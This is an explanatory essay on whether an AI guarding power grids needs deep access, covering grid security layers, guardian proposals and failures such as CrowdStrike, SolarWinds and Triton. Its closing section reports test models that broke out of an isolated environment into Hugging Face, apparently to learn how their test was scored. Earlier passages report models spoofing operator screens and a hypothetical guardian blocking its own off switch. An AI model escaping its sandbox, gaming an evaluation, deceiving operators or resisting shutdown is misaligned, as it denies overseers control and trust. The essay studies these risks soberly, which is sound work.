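# Does an AI that protects infrastructure have to be deeply embedded in it?

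## What a guardian AI is and what it means to embed one

A guardian AI is an AI system meant to protect infrastructure, or a whole society, against attack. The infrastructure is usually a power grid, a water system or a communications network, and the attacker may be a criminal group, a hostile state or another AI system. The term covers everything from security software that utilities already run to a superintelligent protector that nobody has built. In each case, the AI may be unable to stop an attack on a grid unless it is inside the grid with authority over the equipment, and that authority means it can cause a blackout itself if it malfunctions or somebody takes it over.

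Today's security software does fairly narrow work. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on autonomous cyber defence, describes the usual arrangement, in which a central platform gathers records from computers and network equipment, checks them against a library of detection rules and raises an alert when it finds a match. Some reactive steps then run automatically, but people still make the higher-level decisions.

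AI agents go further because they can choose and carry out actions as well as analyse data. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) grades agents by autonomy. Some only recommend actions, others complete part of a task but need approval at critical points, and the most autonomous work largely without approval. Offensive agents are concentrated in this last group, which includes only a small minority of defensive agents.

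Researchers have built experimental guardian AIs with more freedom to act. The defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) has administrator credentials and a map of the network it protects. It repeatedly checks logs and traffic, and when it finds signs of an intruder it can add firewall rules, end suspicious processes, replace passwords, isolate an infected machine or set up decoys. A language model picks the response, so it may respond differently to the same evidence. The experiments ran on practice networks, where a wrong choice couldn't cut off anyone's electricity.

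The superintelligent guardian is hypothetical. Its proponents imagine a system with worldwide authority that would predict catastrophic threats, prepare defences in advance and keep constant watch. Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny" is a more modest version, only slightly smarter than people. Evidence from current products and agents applies to a superintelligent guardian by analogy at best, but it applies much more directly to the guardians that a grid operator could buy in the next few years.

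### Operational technology and the office network

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that measure and control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines. Information technology (IT) handles email, billing and documents. The two increasingly use the same hardware and network protocols, but a security tool designed for one may not suit the other.

Security methods that work in an office often don't work on operational technology (OT), the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the differences. An IT department can reboot a misbehaving server, but a reboot may be unacceptable on a control network, where owners often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT commonly stays in service for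 10 to 15 and sometimes longer. Some OT lacks the memory to run security software, and some vendors withdraw support if the owner installs another company's security product without their agreement. NIST ranks safety first for OT, then availability, with confidentiality last, and considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

Many older grid protocols also have no built-in way to check who sent a message. Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* that equipment that uses these protocols cannot distinguish a forged command from a genuine one. Anyone who can send a message on the right part of the network can operate the equipment.

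This matters for any guardian adapted from office security. Ending a process or disconnecting a machine is a routine response on a corporate network, and the experimental defender described above does both. On a control network, the guardian might end the process that shows operators the state of a substation.

### The layers of a power grid

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by how close it is to the physical process. The grid version below mainly follows Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues, who merge Levels 4 and 5, which *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) keeps separate.

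| Level | Function | On a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Physical process | Transformers, circuit breakers, sensors |
| 1 | Local control | Protective relays and other controllers in substations |
| 2 | Supervisory control | The control-room system from which operators watch and command the grid |
| 3 | Operations support | Scheduling, performance monitoring |
| 3.5 | Buffer zone between OT and IT | Servers that pass data across, so that no direct connection exists |
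| 4 | Local business systems | Resource planning, print servers |
| 5 | Corporate network | Email, web servers, internet access |

Suppose a branch falls on a power line. A sensor at Level 0 registers the surge in current, and a protective relay at Level 1 opens the breaker. Such devices usually carry local programming that lets them act without the control centre. The control-room system (SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition) polls field equipment every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example. Unless the substation sends a priority alarm first, the operator may learn of the fault only after the relay has opened the breaker.

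Attacks tend to start in the office, with a stolen password or a phishing email, and move down towards the equipment. In December 2016 malware known as Industroyer caused an outage of about an hour in Kyiv. According to Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues, it sent valid commands to open circuit breakers, and monitoring tools that did not interpret the protocol could not distinguish these from authorised ones. Other parts of the malware attacked protective relays, corrupted device settings and wiped engineering workstations, which made it harder to restore power.

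The standard precaution is to separate the levels with firewalls. NIST advises rules that let only neighbouring levels communicate, so a business computer at Level 4 cannot connect directly to anything at Levels 0 to 2. In practice, however, companies that coordinate thousands of rooftop solar plants and batteries connect to them over the internet, along paths that bypass the traditional OT boundary. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues note that engineers increasingly treat the Purdue model as a baseline.

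Embedding a guardian in a grid means opening paths for it through this structure. The guardian reads measurements and logs along some paths and writes along others, which means sending commands or changing settings. How deeply it is embedded depends much more on what it can read and write than on where its servers are. A guardian in a distant data centre that can write to Level 1 is far more deeply embedded than one in the substation that receives a copy of the traffic but can't send anything.

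### Four degrees of access

With *offline access*, the guardian studies designs, code or copies of a system and never connects to the running one. It can find flaws that an attacker might use, but it cannot detect an attack in progress. It produces reports or proposed repairs, which people review and install. Some US utilities already do something close to this. Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that Duke Energy and others search for software flaws with Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic has not released to the general public. Mythos also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that, according to POWER's *Project Glasswing*, often runs firewalls and critical infrastructure. If an offline guardian stops, the search for flaws ends but the grid keeps running. If it turns hostile, either because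 someone captures it or because it has aims of its own, it could hide a flaw, leak one to an attacker or slip a new one into a repair. A sabotaged repair can do serious harm, but it has to pass human reviewers and takes time.

*Monitoring-only access* means that the guardian receives data from the protected system but has no technical means of sending anything back. A data diode, a hardware link that physically lets data travel in only one direction, can enforce this. The guardian sees whatever live traffic and measurements the operator exports and can warn people, who then take any action needed. The US Energy Department is funding a tool for roughly this task. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* gives the department's own figure of 95 percent for the tool's accuracy in detecting and locating threats to energy systems. Official guidance on AI in OT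 also tends to favour one-way designs.

If a guardian that only monitors the grid stops working, the grid keeps running, but without that monitoring. A hostile one can withhold warnings during an attack, flood the control room with false alarms, leak information about the network or give bad advice. *SoK*, a survey of AI risks to infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), describes a grid assistant that somebody has fed corrupted documents. It recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator under time pressure carries it out, so the assistant can cause harm without being connected to the breakers.

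A guardian with *bounded access* may take a short list of defensive actions, and something outside the guardian limits their scope and effect. Thapa and colleagues define a similar pattern, "bounded deployment", by its limits on authority, connectivity and how far the consequences of an error can reach. The permitted actions are typically containment actions, which limit an attack without operating the physical process. For example, the guardian may close a connection or isolate a network segment, but it cannot open a breaker. It sees about as much as a monitoring-only guardian.

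If a bounded guardian stops, the grid keeps running, though somebody may have to undo an isolation it left in place. A hostile one can misuse the actions on its list, for example by cutting the control room off from substations. A March 2019 attack that made firewalls at the US renewable energy company sPower reboot continuously gives some idea of the harm. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues count more than 12 hours of communication outages and a 500-megawatt "blind spot", but no loss of supply. However, NIST describes a scenario in which the loss of a communications network takes a large generator offline and starts a cascade of blackouts, so even a power that doesn't act directly on the physical process needs careful limits.

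*Deep access* is standing permission to read from and send commands to most parts of the protected system, without asking each time. The guardian sees everything the operators see and more, and it can do what they can, including opening breakers, changing relay settings and reloading controllers. A hostile guardian would start with roughly the access that Industroyer's makers had to break in to get. If a guardian that only defended the grid stops working, the grid keeps running undefended (protective dependence). If the guardian also helped run the grid, the grid stops with it (functional dependence).

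*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) reserves full automation for jobs such as balancing load within milliseconds, where people are too slow, and even there it recommends predefined safety limits and a fallback. For restoring service after an outage, it recommends that a person approve each step. The paper's scale measures human oversight rather than access, but oversight can limit access. A guardian that must obtain approval for every command does not have deep access in the sense used here, however many systems it can reach, because someone else decides whether it can act.

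### One guardian for a hundred operators

Suppose a supplier offers a group of 100 regional grid operators a single shared guardian AI, which it would train, host and update for all of them. Each operator has its own control room, substations and staff, and can run its grid today without a guardian. Power lines join neighbouring regions, so a disturbance in one can spread to the next. The operators have to decide whether to accept the offer and which degree of access to grant. They worry, for example, about an intruder who has entered one operator's office network with a stolen password and is working towards the control room.

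When 100 operators share one guardian, what it learns from an intrusion at one can protect the other 99 within minutes. Sharing also makes losses of protection rarer but more widespread. Suppose each guardian has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year (an invented figure). With 100 separate guardians that fail independently, the chance that at least one operator loses protection in a year is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but more than three would rarely lose it in the same year. With one shared guardian, the chance is only 1 percent, but all 100 operators would lose protection together. The expected number of operators affected is one per year in both cases.

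Engineers call the second pattern a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many systems at once because they share a component. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromised AI supply chain can create this risk across otherwise independent organisations. The utilities now testing Mythos already share a model, though only for a task close to offline work.

### The dilemma

The operators' engineers might put their worry as an argument:

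1. Effective defence of infrastructure needs access to it.
2. Access makes a failure of the guardian a failure of the infrastructure.
3. Removing the access removes the defence.
4. Therefore separating the guardian from the infrastructure is self-defeating.

The case for premise 1 is mostly about speed. *BlueSTAR* gives 29 minutes as the average time between an intruder's first entry and the move to a second machine, and 27 seconds as the fastest observed. A defender that can only file reports may be too late. Premise 2 gives the reason for wanting a separation. The conclusion follows only if "access" means the same thing in every line of the argument, and the four degrees differ a good deal in what they let a guardian do.

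Someone who favours deep access accepts the conclusion and tells the operators to embed the guardian. They dispute premise 2, although few could deny it outright, since even a guardian that almost never fails may take down the grid when it does. They argue that such a failure isn't likely enough, or bad enough compared with an undefended grid, to justify keeping the guardian out.

Supporters of monitoring-only guardians reject premise 3. They argue that a guardian that cannot send commands would still spot the intruder in the office network and warn the 100 operators, whose staff could then act. They accept premise 1 only if "access" means the ability to read.

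People who would give the guardian only a few bounded powers deny premise 2 for those powers. They think the shared guardian could close the intruder's connection at any of the hundred operators, and a firewall or controller that it cannot reconfigure would stop it from doing much else. A failure of the guardian would then break some connections but leave the power on.

The redesign position is an objection to premise 1. If a forged command cannot push a transformer past its physical limits and staff can run a substation by hand, fewer attacks need a guardian to stop them. An AI with offline access could still help by finding weak points that engineers should remove.

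## The case for giving the guardian deep access

People proposed automated defenders with sweeping powers in the 1980s, long before anyone could build one. Those proposals deal with hypothetical threats far bigger than a stolen password at a regional grid operator, but supporters of deep access still use much of their reasoning. The newer arguments, about how fast attacks move and how hard intruders are to remove, can draw on laboratory tests and real incidents.

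### Active shields and the AI Nanny

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book mainly about nanotechnology, K. Eric Drexler worried about microscopic machines that could copy themselves. He doubted that any fixed wall would hold against large-scale, organised attackers, so he proposed an "active shield", an automated defence that would work somewhat like white blood cells and fight dangerous replicators of all sorts.

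Drexler expected such a shield to win because defenders have prepared positions, stockpiled resources and detailed local knowledge, while attackers have only what they can gather in secret. An immune system that recognises a germ, for example, can call on the whole body. Supporters of deep access can make much the same argument about a power grid. A guardian that has spent years inside the network can recognise ordinary traffic and use every firewall and server there. If the operators keep it outside, it loses most of that advantage.

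Drexler also saw that a defence this powerful would frighten people, since most weapons that can stop an attack can also start one. He therefore proposed limiting what the shield could do. He imagined a space-based system that senses a launch, assesses whether it looks like a first strike, and fires only at a massive flight of missiles. Nobody could use it to attack or to blockade space, and its builders might even make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's. No general would command it from day to day, and rival countries could inspect its designs and components to confirm these limits. He extended the term "active shield" to any automated or semi-automated system that protects without threatening.

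A shield like that gives supporters of deep access only part of what they want, because it acts without waiting for permission but can do only one thing. The rule works for missiles because a mass launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Intrusions into a grid are harder to recognise. The Industroyer malware opened breakers in Kyiv with valid commands, so a guardian would have had to judge whether the operator meant to send them. That judgement takes discretion, and the more discretion a guardian has, the less an inspector can predict what it will do.

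Even a narrow shield makes mistakes. An article on the website Nanotechnology Now considers an emergency strike that would normally need a president's launch codes. It accepts that there would be no time for verification ("to delay is to die") but still opposes letting a machine launch the strike, because a computer error or malevolent intent could kill millions. This is a good objection for weapons of mass destruction, but it is much weaker when the worst result of a false alarm is that an engineer loses a remote connection for an hour.

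Ben Goertzel's proposal is far broader. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, lists the components of a hypothetical system that would protect humanity from its own technology for a while:

- general intelligence somewhat above the human level
- connections to powerful worldwide surveillance systems, both online and in the physical world
- control of a massive contingent of robots, with links to the world's building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars
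- a design that makes it choose whichever actions it calculates will best serve an explicit set of goals
- a set of preprogrammed goals

Goertzel calls the Nanny "mildly superhuman", though he also suggests that it might be as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. Its goals would include ending disease and scarcity, and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Strong inhibitions would keep it from rewriting its goals, from rapidly changing its own intelligence, and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

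He defends the idea with five premises. Halting technological progress is impracticable. As it continues, small groups will be able to do more damage with less skill and money, and people will become less able to watch for it. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good "Singularity", the runaway change that superhuman AI might set off. Holding back new technology for a very long time would be undesirable, so the Nanny has to step down eventually. The argument for worldwide access rests on the premises about small groups, because a guardian can't stop people it can't observe.

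The Nanny's only limits are in its goals, so nothing outside it would hold it back if those goals turned out wrong. Goertzel calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution. He would give the Nanny a further goal of staying open-minded about whether it has misread the others, but he concedes that it might misread that one too. The Nanny would also have a mandate to prevent technologies that threaten its ability to do its job, which could well include an off switch. Goertzel replies that people should get a feel for such a system before giving it too much power, and should compare it with the alternatives rather than with perfect safety.

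### Whether anyone would trust it enough

Even if the guardian is well behaved, its owners may refuse it the powers it needs. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that in many scenarios powerful and well-behaved AGIs would fail to protect the world from out-of-control ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is hypothetical AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may be short of resources, and people's lack of trust in the good AGIs would hold them back.

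A trustworthy guardian may look exactly like a treacherous one that is waiting for its chance. A sensible operator who can't tell them apart will withhold dangerous powers from both, while nobody restrains the attacker. Byrnes considers building a friendly guardian that is "non-corrigible", which would not let people correct it or shut it down, or preventing everyone, by force if necessary, from building AGI at all. He thinks such measures are unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use an AGI aggressively and partly because an imperfect attempt could end in disaster.

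Distrusting a guardian has a downside, which people who want to restrict it should take into account. But the operators would be right to accept that downside for as long as they have no good way to check whether the guardian can be trusted. Byrnes's argument is at least as much a reason to work on checking guardians as a reason to give them deep access.

It is also unclear how much power the guardian would need. The online essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* warns that hostile AGIs could get around even the best AGI-run network security. They could hide, set up factories that build more factories, and improve themselves until they found an attack that worked. If so, deep access to every computer network on Earth would not be enough, and the guardian would need something like the Nanny's robots and cameras. Another essay, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, describes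 a less bleak possibility, in which the first hostile AIs are roughly a match for humanity or weaker. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might gamble on an early attempt with poor odds, and a guardian with modest powers might be able to handle it.

### Speed

The arguments for deep access in the next few years don't need superintelligence. The most common one is about speed. A guardian prevents harm only if

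*detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm*

where the clock starts at the intruder's first visible step. Detection is how long the guardian takes to notice, decision is how long somebody or something takes to choose a response, and action is how long the response takes to work.

A laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen gives some idea of how quickly attacks could come to cause harm. Its staff had frontier AI models attack an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of office and industrial devices and real controllers. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the models started with almost no information about the plant and achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model needed little more than 16 minutes to break in at the edge of the network, reach the control zone and start acting there. The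 models had to get human approval before doing anything physical, so the 16 minutes cover the time to get within reach of the equipment but exclude any time needed to damage it.

Suppose an intruder this fast enters one of the 100 grid operators' networks, and treat those 16 minutes as the time it takes to do harm. The guardian detects the intruder after two minutes, and cutting the link to the control network takes one more. If a person has to decide, an on-call engineer needs 20 minutes to read the alert, look through the logs and call the control room. Apart from the 16 minutes, these figures and the doubling in the last row are invented.

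| Who decides | Detection | Decision | Action | Total | Time to harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 2 min | 20 min | 1 min | 23 min | 16 min | Too late |
| The guardian | 2 min | 5 sec | 1 min | about 3 min | 16 min | In time |
| A person, with defences that slow the intruder | 2 min | 20 min | 1 min | 23 min | 32 min | In time |

The engineer in the first row would have had 13 minutes to decide (16 − 2 − 1). A well-staffed control room might manage that at noon, but probably not at three in the morning. The fastest intruder in *BlueSTAR*'s figures reached a second machine in 27 seconds, too quickly for any engineer to prevent that first move.

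The last row shows that operators can also gain an advantage by slowing the attacker. In the Booz Allen test, firewalls, network segmentation and security software on individual machines slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start. The models often found another way, but the search took time, which helps human defenders because they are short of it.

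There are reasons to be cautious about the 16-minute figure. It comes from a single run, and Help Net Security's account mentions no human defenders trying to stop the models. Booz Allen, which chose the plant and the objectives, also has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells Vellox Labs Guile, which it promotes as a defence against autonomous attacks. The result may still be correct, but another laboratory should repeat the test before a utility bases its defences on that number.

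Real attacks on grids have taken much longer to prepare. In October 2022 Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, tripped circuit breakers in Ukraine to coincide with a mass missile strike. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it had first spent months learning the decision logic of the control systems in Ukrainian substations. If defenders can see signs of such preparation, the condition becomes easy to meet. If the attackers need 90 days, defenders who detect them after 30 days, argue for a week and take a day to act still have 52 days to spare. Defenders who take 100 days to detect them lose even if they decide instantly. Against a slow attacker, better detection helps far more than an automatic response.

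It is uncertain how long that will remain true. One attack isn't enough to establish a rule, and attackers can do some of their preparation on their own equipment, where no guardian would see it. AI may also shorten the part that happens inside the network. In the Booz Allen test, a single run covered work that used to take several specialists days. The evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. According to Help Net Security, the industrial security firm Dragos reported that intruders had used commercial AI models to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector system as a possible route towards OT, but Dragos found no evidence that the intruders reached the control systems. Attackers have recently disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly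 attributed any of those attacks to AI.

Even if attacks become as fast as the test suggests, their speed justifies less than many supporters of deep access claim. Some defensive action has to be automatic when an attacker can finish before a person has decided, but that doesn't settle how many actions the guardian may take or on how much equipment. A protective relay already opens its breaker without human approval, and it has authority over very little else. For the intruder in the table, the automatic action was to cut one link, which an operator could authorise in advance.

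A supporter of deep access would answer that nobody knows in advance which link to cut. The models in the test often switched methods when blocked, and a guardian with only one permitted response would have no way to stop an intruder who got around it. This is a fair argument for giving the guardian several responses, and perhaps for letting it combine them. The argument weakens as the permitted responses expand to include actions that can themselves cause a blackout.

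Automatic action also removes the person who might have caught a mistake. Suppose the shared guardian examines 10,000 suspicious events a year across the 100 operators and wrongly acts on one in every 1,000 (both figures are invented). It then makes ten mistaken interventions a year. These might only inconvenience a few engineers if each one closes a connection, but if each one opens breakers at a major substation, customers lose power ten times a year without an attack. Security software with high privileges has already brought down systems it was supposed to protect, so the harm from errors should be weighed along with the harm from delay.

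### Visibility inside the network

A guardian at the edge of the network can detect who comes in but may miss what they do next. The Industroyer malware sent valid commands, which a guardian could have recognised as absurd only by checking them against what the grid was doing at that moment. That check requires measurements from the substations as well as records of network traffic.

The guardian also needs readings from a source that the intruder doesn't control. Help Net Security reports that one of the models in the Booz Allen test worked out that it could send real commands to the controllers and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. A guardian that relied on the control room's display would have seen a healthy plant, as the operators would. If it could compare the display with readings taken directly from the sensors, it might notice that they disagreed.

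A guardian shared among the 100 operators can also compare events across companies. The same odd login at nine companies on one night is much more significant than an odd login at just one. These comparisons may help identify who is responsible, which can matter as much as what they did. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times. Participants played senior US national security officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they put great weight on quickly finding out who was responsible.

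Many participants thought that current capabilities were insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as far as it had in the scenario. They asked for rapid AI and cyber analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan prepared before the crisis. These opinions come from an imagined emergency and don't show what would work in a real one. Still, their priorities don't include standing authority for an AI to operate infrastructure. The analysis they wanted needs data, and resilience is mostly a matter of engineering.

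Most of the argument from visibility therefore supports giving the guardian read access. The exception is when somebody has altered a controller's program but the controller is behaving normally for now. A guardian that only monitors traffic may see nothing wrong, so it would have to send the controller a message to check which program is running. This requires a limited ability to send messages, but far less access than reprogramming the controller would.

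### Removing an intruder who is already inside

Cutting a connection can isolate an intruder but doesn't remove them. Malicious code already in a relay and set to run on a certain date needs no connection. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) describes threats "already lurking within OT systems". It appeared in Booz Allen's own magazine, so the firm's commercial interest applies here too, but the months Sandworm spent on Ukraine's substations make the claim believable.

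The best argument for deep access is that a guardian with only a few containment powers can't remove an intruder. Removal means replacing passwords, rebuilding engineering workstations and reloading controllers from clean copies, which requires write access to the equipment at every level the intruder may have reached. This may have to be done at many operators at about the same time, because an intruder who keeps a foothold at one company may use it to get back into its neighbours.

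The hypothetical extreme is an AI that hunts another AI. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper published in November of that year, asks what the United States could do on its own and at short notice about a rogue AI that had spread across the world and threatened human survival. He also considers electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons in space, which by his rough estimate would take about 150 detonations to cover a tenth of the Earth's land, and a shutdown of the internet, which he doubts would be complete. Against that competition a "hunter/killer AI" looks comparatively attractive. It would follow the rogue AI from system to system and erase it. Vermeer sets three minimum requirements:

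1. It must have advanced offensive cyber capabilities, so that it can establish itself on new systems and run there.
2. It must be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an adaptable opponent that has substantial computing resources of its own.
3. It must ultimately remain under human control or be effectively aligned with humans.

Vermeer takes for granted that a hunter AI could be built, since whoever built the rogue AI has already shown that it can be done. He doubts that the hunter could both compete with the rogue AI and stay under control, and thinks the two may be mutually exclusive. A hunter without the rogue AI's independence might lose to it, and guardrails that kept the hunter under control might also make it too weak to compete. He suggests that greater computing power might make up for these constraints, if capability follows it. The hunter could have whole data centres to itself,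 while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power from scattered devices. Vermeer calls the whole idea highly speculative, and mainly concludes that governments should plan together beforehand and prevent such a crisis.

The hunter needs to break into systems because their owners haven't let it in. If the 100 operators had given a guardian deep access in advance, it could start work at once with the passwords it already had. This is probably the most practical argument for arranging access before a crisis. However, early access doesn't help meet the third requirement, and an AI that turned against its owners could use the same passwords to act just as quickly.

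A guardian rarely needs deep access in the full sense, which means both broad access and permission to act without asking. Containing an intruder requires quick action and removing it requires broad access, but one job rarely requires both at the same time. Once the guardian has contained the intruder, staff can usually take days to clean up, with a person approving each step. Full deep access becomes necessary only if the intruder recaptures machines faster than people can clean them.

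Suppose the intruder holds 1,500 machines across the 100 operators, and each operator's staff can clean two a day, for a total of 200. If the intruder takes 300 new machines a day, the staff fall further behind. A guardian that cleaned 1,000 a day would finish in a little over two days (1,500 ÷ (1,000 − 300)). But if containment cut the intruder's gains to 50 machines a day, the staff could finish by themselves in ten days (1,500 ÷ (200 − 50)). The numbers are invented, and a real intruder wouldn't spread at a steady rate, but the example shows that the need for a guardian to clean machines depends heavily on whether containment works.

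Expecting the guardian to clean 1,000 machines a day may be optimistic, because owners often can't reboot control equipment at will. A guardian that rebooted it anyway to clean faster could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent, and deeper access wouldn't change how long a substation can safely go without its controllers. If containment fails and the intruder spreads at machine speed, the operators might have to accept that risk. They would then face something like Vermeer's rogue AI and need the kind of guardian he doubts anyone could control.

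## How a trusted defender can bring down what it protects

A defender with authority over a system can bring it down by mistake, because someone has taken control of the defender, or because the defender does something its operators never wanted. All three have happened since 2017, though not with a guardian AI on a power grid. The cases below come from commercial security software, a plant's safety equipment and AI models under test, and some apply to a future guardian much more directly than others.

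### Error: the CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, a routine update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows*. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer it protects. The sensor looks for signs of an attack and can block a malicious process without human approval, so it works rather like a small guardian with deep access to one machine.

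Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory and devices for every other program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that from there the sensor can see processes start and files change across the whole computer, and can stop malware from being saved to disk. It can also load early during startup, before malware that might otherwise get in first. But mistakes made with the highest privileges can have major consequences, as Petri's *Windows 11 25H2* points out. Windows closes an ordinary application that fails and keeps running, but it halts the whole machine when kernel code fails.

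CrowdStrike updates the sensor's detection rules by sending out small files, without changing the program itself. In February 2024 it introduced a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first, because the early rules accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never read it. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value in field 21. The sensor read past the end of its list into other memory and crashed the computer. Many machines crashed again every time they restarted, because the sensor loaded before anyone could remove the file.

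CrowdStrike's precautions all failed to catch the fault. Its 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard. A separate program checked each file before release but assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. Microsoft's certification scheme tested every new version of the sensor with the rule files that existed at the time, so it couldn't reveal a problem in a file written months later. CrowdStrike was also somewhat reassured because earlier rules of the same type had worked normally in the spring. It released the new file without trying it on a small group of customers first.

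CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that couldn't start couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. About 99 percent of the sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update, which would be far too long a wait for a grid's control room.

The faulty file belonged to a set of hand-written rules separate from Falcon's AI models, so this was not an AI failure. The case is still relevant because a guardian AI, like Falcon, would need frequent updates to keep up with attackers' changing methods. Updates to an AI model are also harder to check, because nobody can list everything that a retrained model will do differently, whereas an engineer can count the fields in a rule.

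Microsoft has since changed how security products can work on Windows. At a meeting it held in September 2024, customers and security companies asked for ways to protect computers with software that runs outside the kernel, according to Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). The following June, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of a platform on which antivirus products run like ordinary applications. Security companies in Microsoft's partner programme must release updates gradually and watch for problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). Microsoft also offers a recovery tool that detects widespread start-up failures and installs a fix without a technician, but businesses have to switch it on.

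After a security product is moved out of the kernel, the computer still depends on it for protection but can keep running if it crashes. This suggests that a defender can sometimes give up access after a bad failure and remain useful, though how useful is less clear. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver entirely. The existence of a new platform also doesn't show that products built on it catch as many attacks.

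### Capture: SolarWinds and Triton

Someone who captures a defender can wait for the moment when it will do the most damage, whereas an accident happens at a random time. A powerful defender also attracts people who want to capture it. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, which discusses hypothetical worldwide defences, argues that people compete for any position of power and that even well-meaning holders become targets.

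The SolarWinds attack of 2020 shows how an intruder can compromise a trusted product at thousands of organisations without breaking into each one. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. Intruders whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the system SolarWinds used to build its software. They added a backdoor, a hidden way in, to a new version of Orion while the system was assembling it. SolarWinds then signed the update with its own digital certificate, so it passed customers' authenticity checks.

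Up to 18,000 organisations installed an affected version from March 2020. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks before it contacted the intruders, who chose a small fraction of the victims to exploit further. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as compromised. The campaign became public only in December, after the security firm FireEye investigated a theft of its own hacking tools and traced it to Orion.

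Customers let the intruders in by following the usual advice to install updates promptly and check their signatures. Gradual release would have limited the CrowdStrike outage, but it would probably have helped very little here, because the infected version of Orion worked normally and the backdoor gave no early sign of trouble. Orion was a monitoring product, but it held passwords for other equipment and could connect to much of the network, so it did not have monitoring-only access in the sense used here.

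The intruders seem to have used SolarWinds for spying, so the case shows how widely an attacker can reach through a compromised supplier, but not how much physical damage would follow. An attacker who compromised the supplier of the 100 grid operators' shared defensive AI could send all of them a validly signed version that the attacker controlled.

In 2017, intruders used malware known as Triton to load their own code onto the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These computers are separate from the ones that run the plant, and they shut it down if, say, a pressure rises too high. The intruders entered the plant's network and took over an engineering workstation that could program the controllers. Each controller had a physical key switch that could have blocked the code, but staff had left the switch in the position that allows reprogramming.

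The attack failed because of a safety check. Each controller had three processors that ran the same program and compared results, and in August 2017 a comparison failed. The controllers shut down the plant, and engineers investigating the shutdown found the malware. Investigators generally think that the intruders were trying to gain lasting control of the safety system and had not meant to stop production. In 2020 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute that it linked to the malware.

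A safety controller can only stop the plant. An attacker who takes control of it can cause an unnecessary shutdown, which is expensive but usually safe, or prevent a necessary one, which could lead to a deadly explosion. Limiting what a defender can do therefore limits the harm from its actions, but not the harm from its failure to act when people rely on it. The same would be true of a guardian AI if grid operators stopped watching for intruders because they expected the AI to do it.

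### Unwanted action: AI agents under test

A guardian AI could also do harm by pursuing its task in ways its operators never authorised, even when its software works as designed and nobody has captured it. The best evidence comes from several incidents in 2026, but these all involved AI agents under test, usually with some safeguards switched off, and none of the agents was assigned to guard anything.

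In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could attack computer systems, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment was highly isolated, with no direct internet access, and the models could install software only through an intermediary. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the intermediary, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI first thought they were looking for the test's answers. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group that investigated the incident, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

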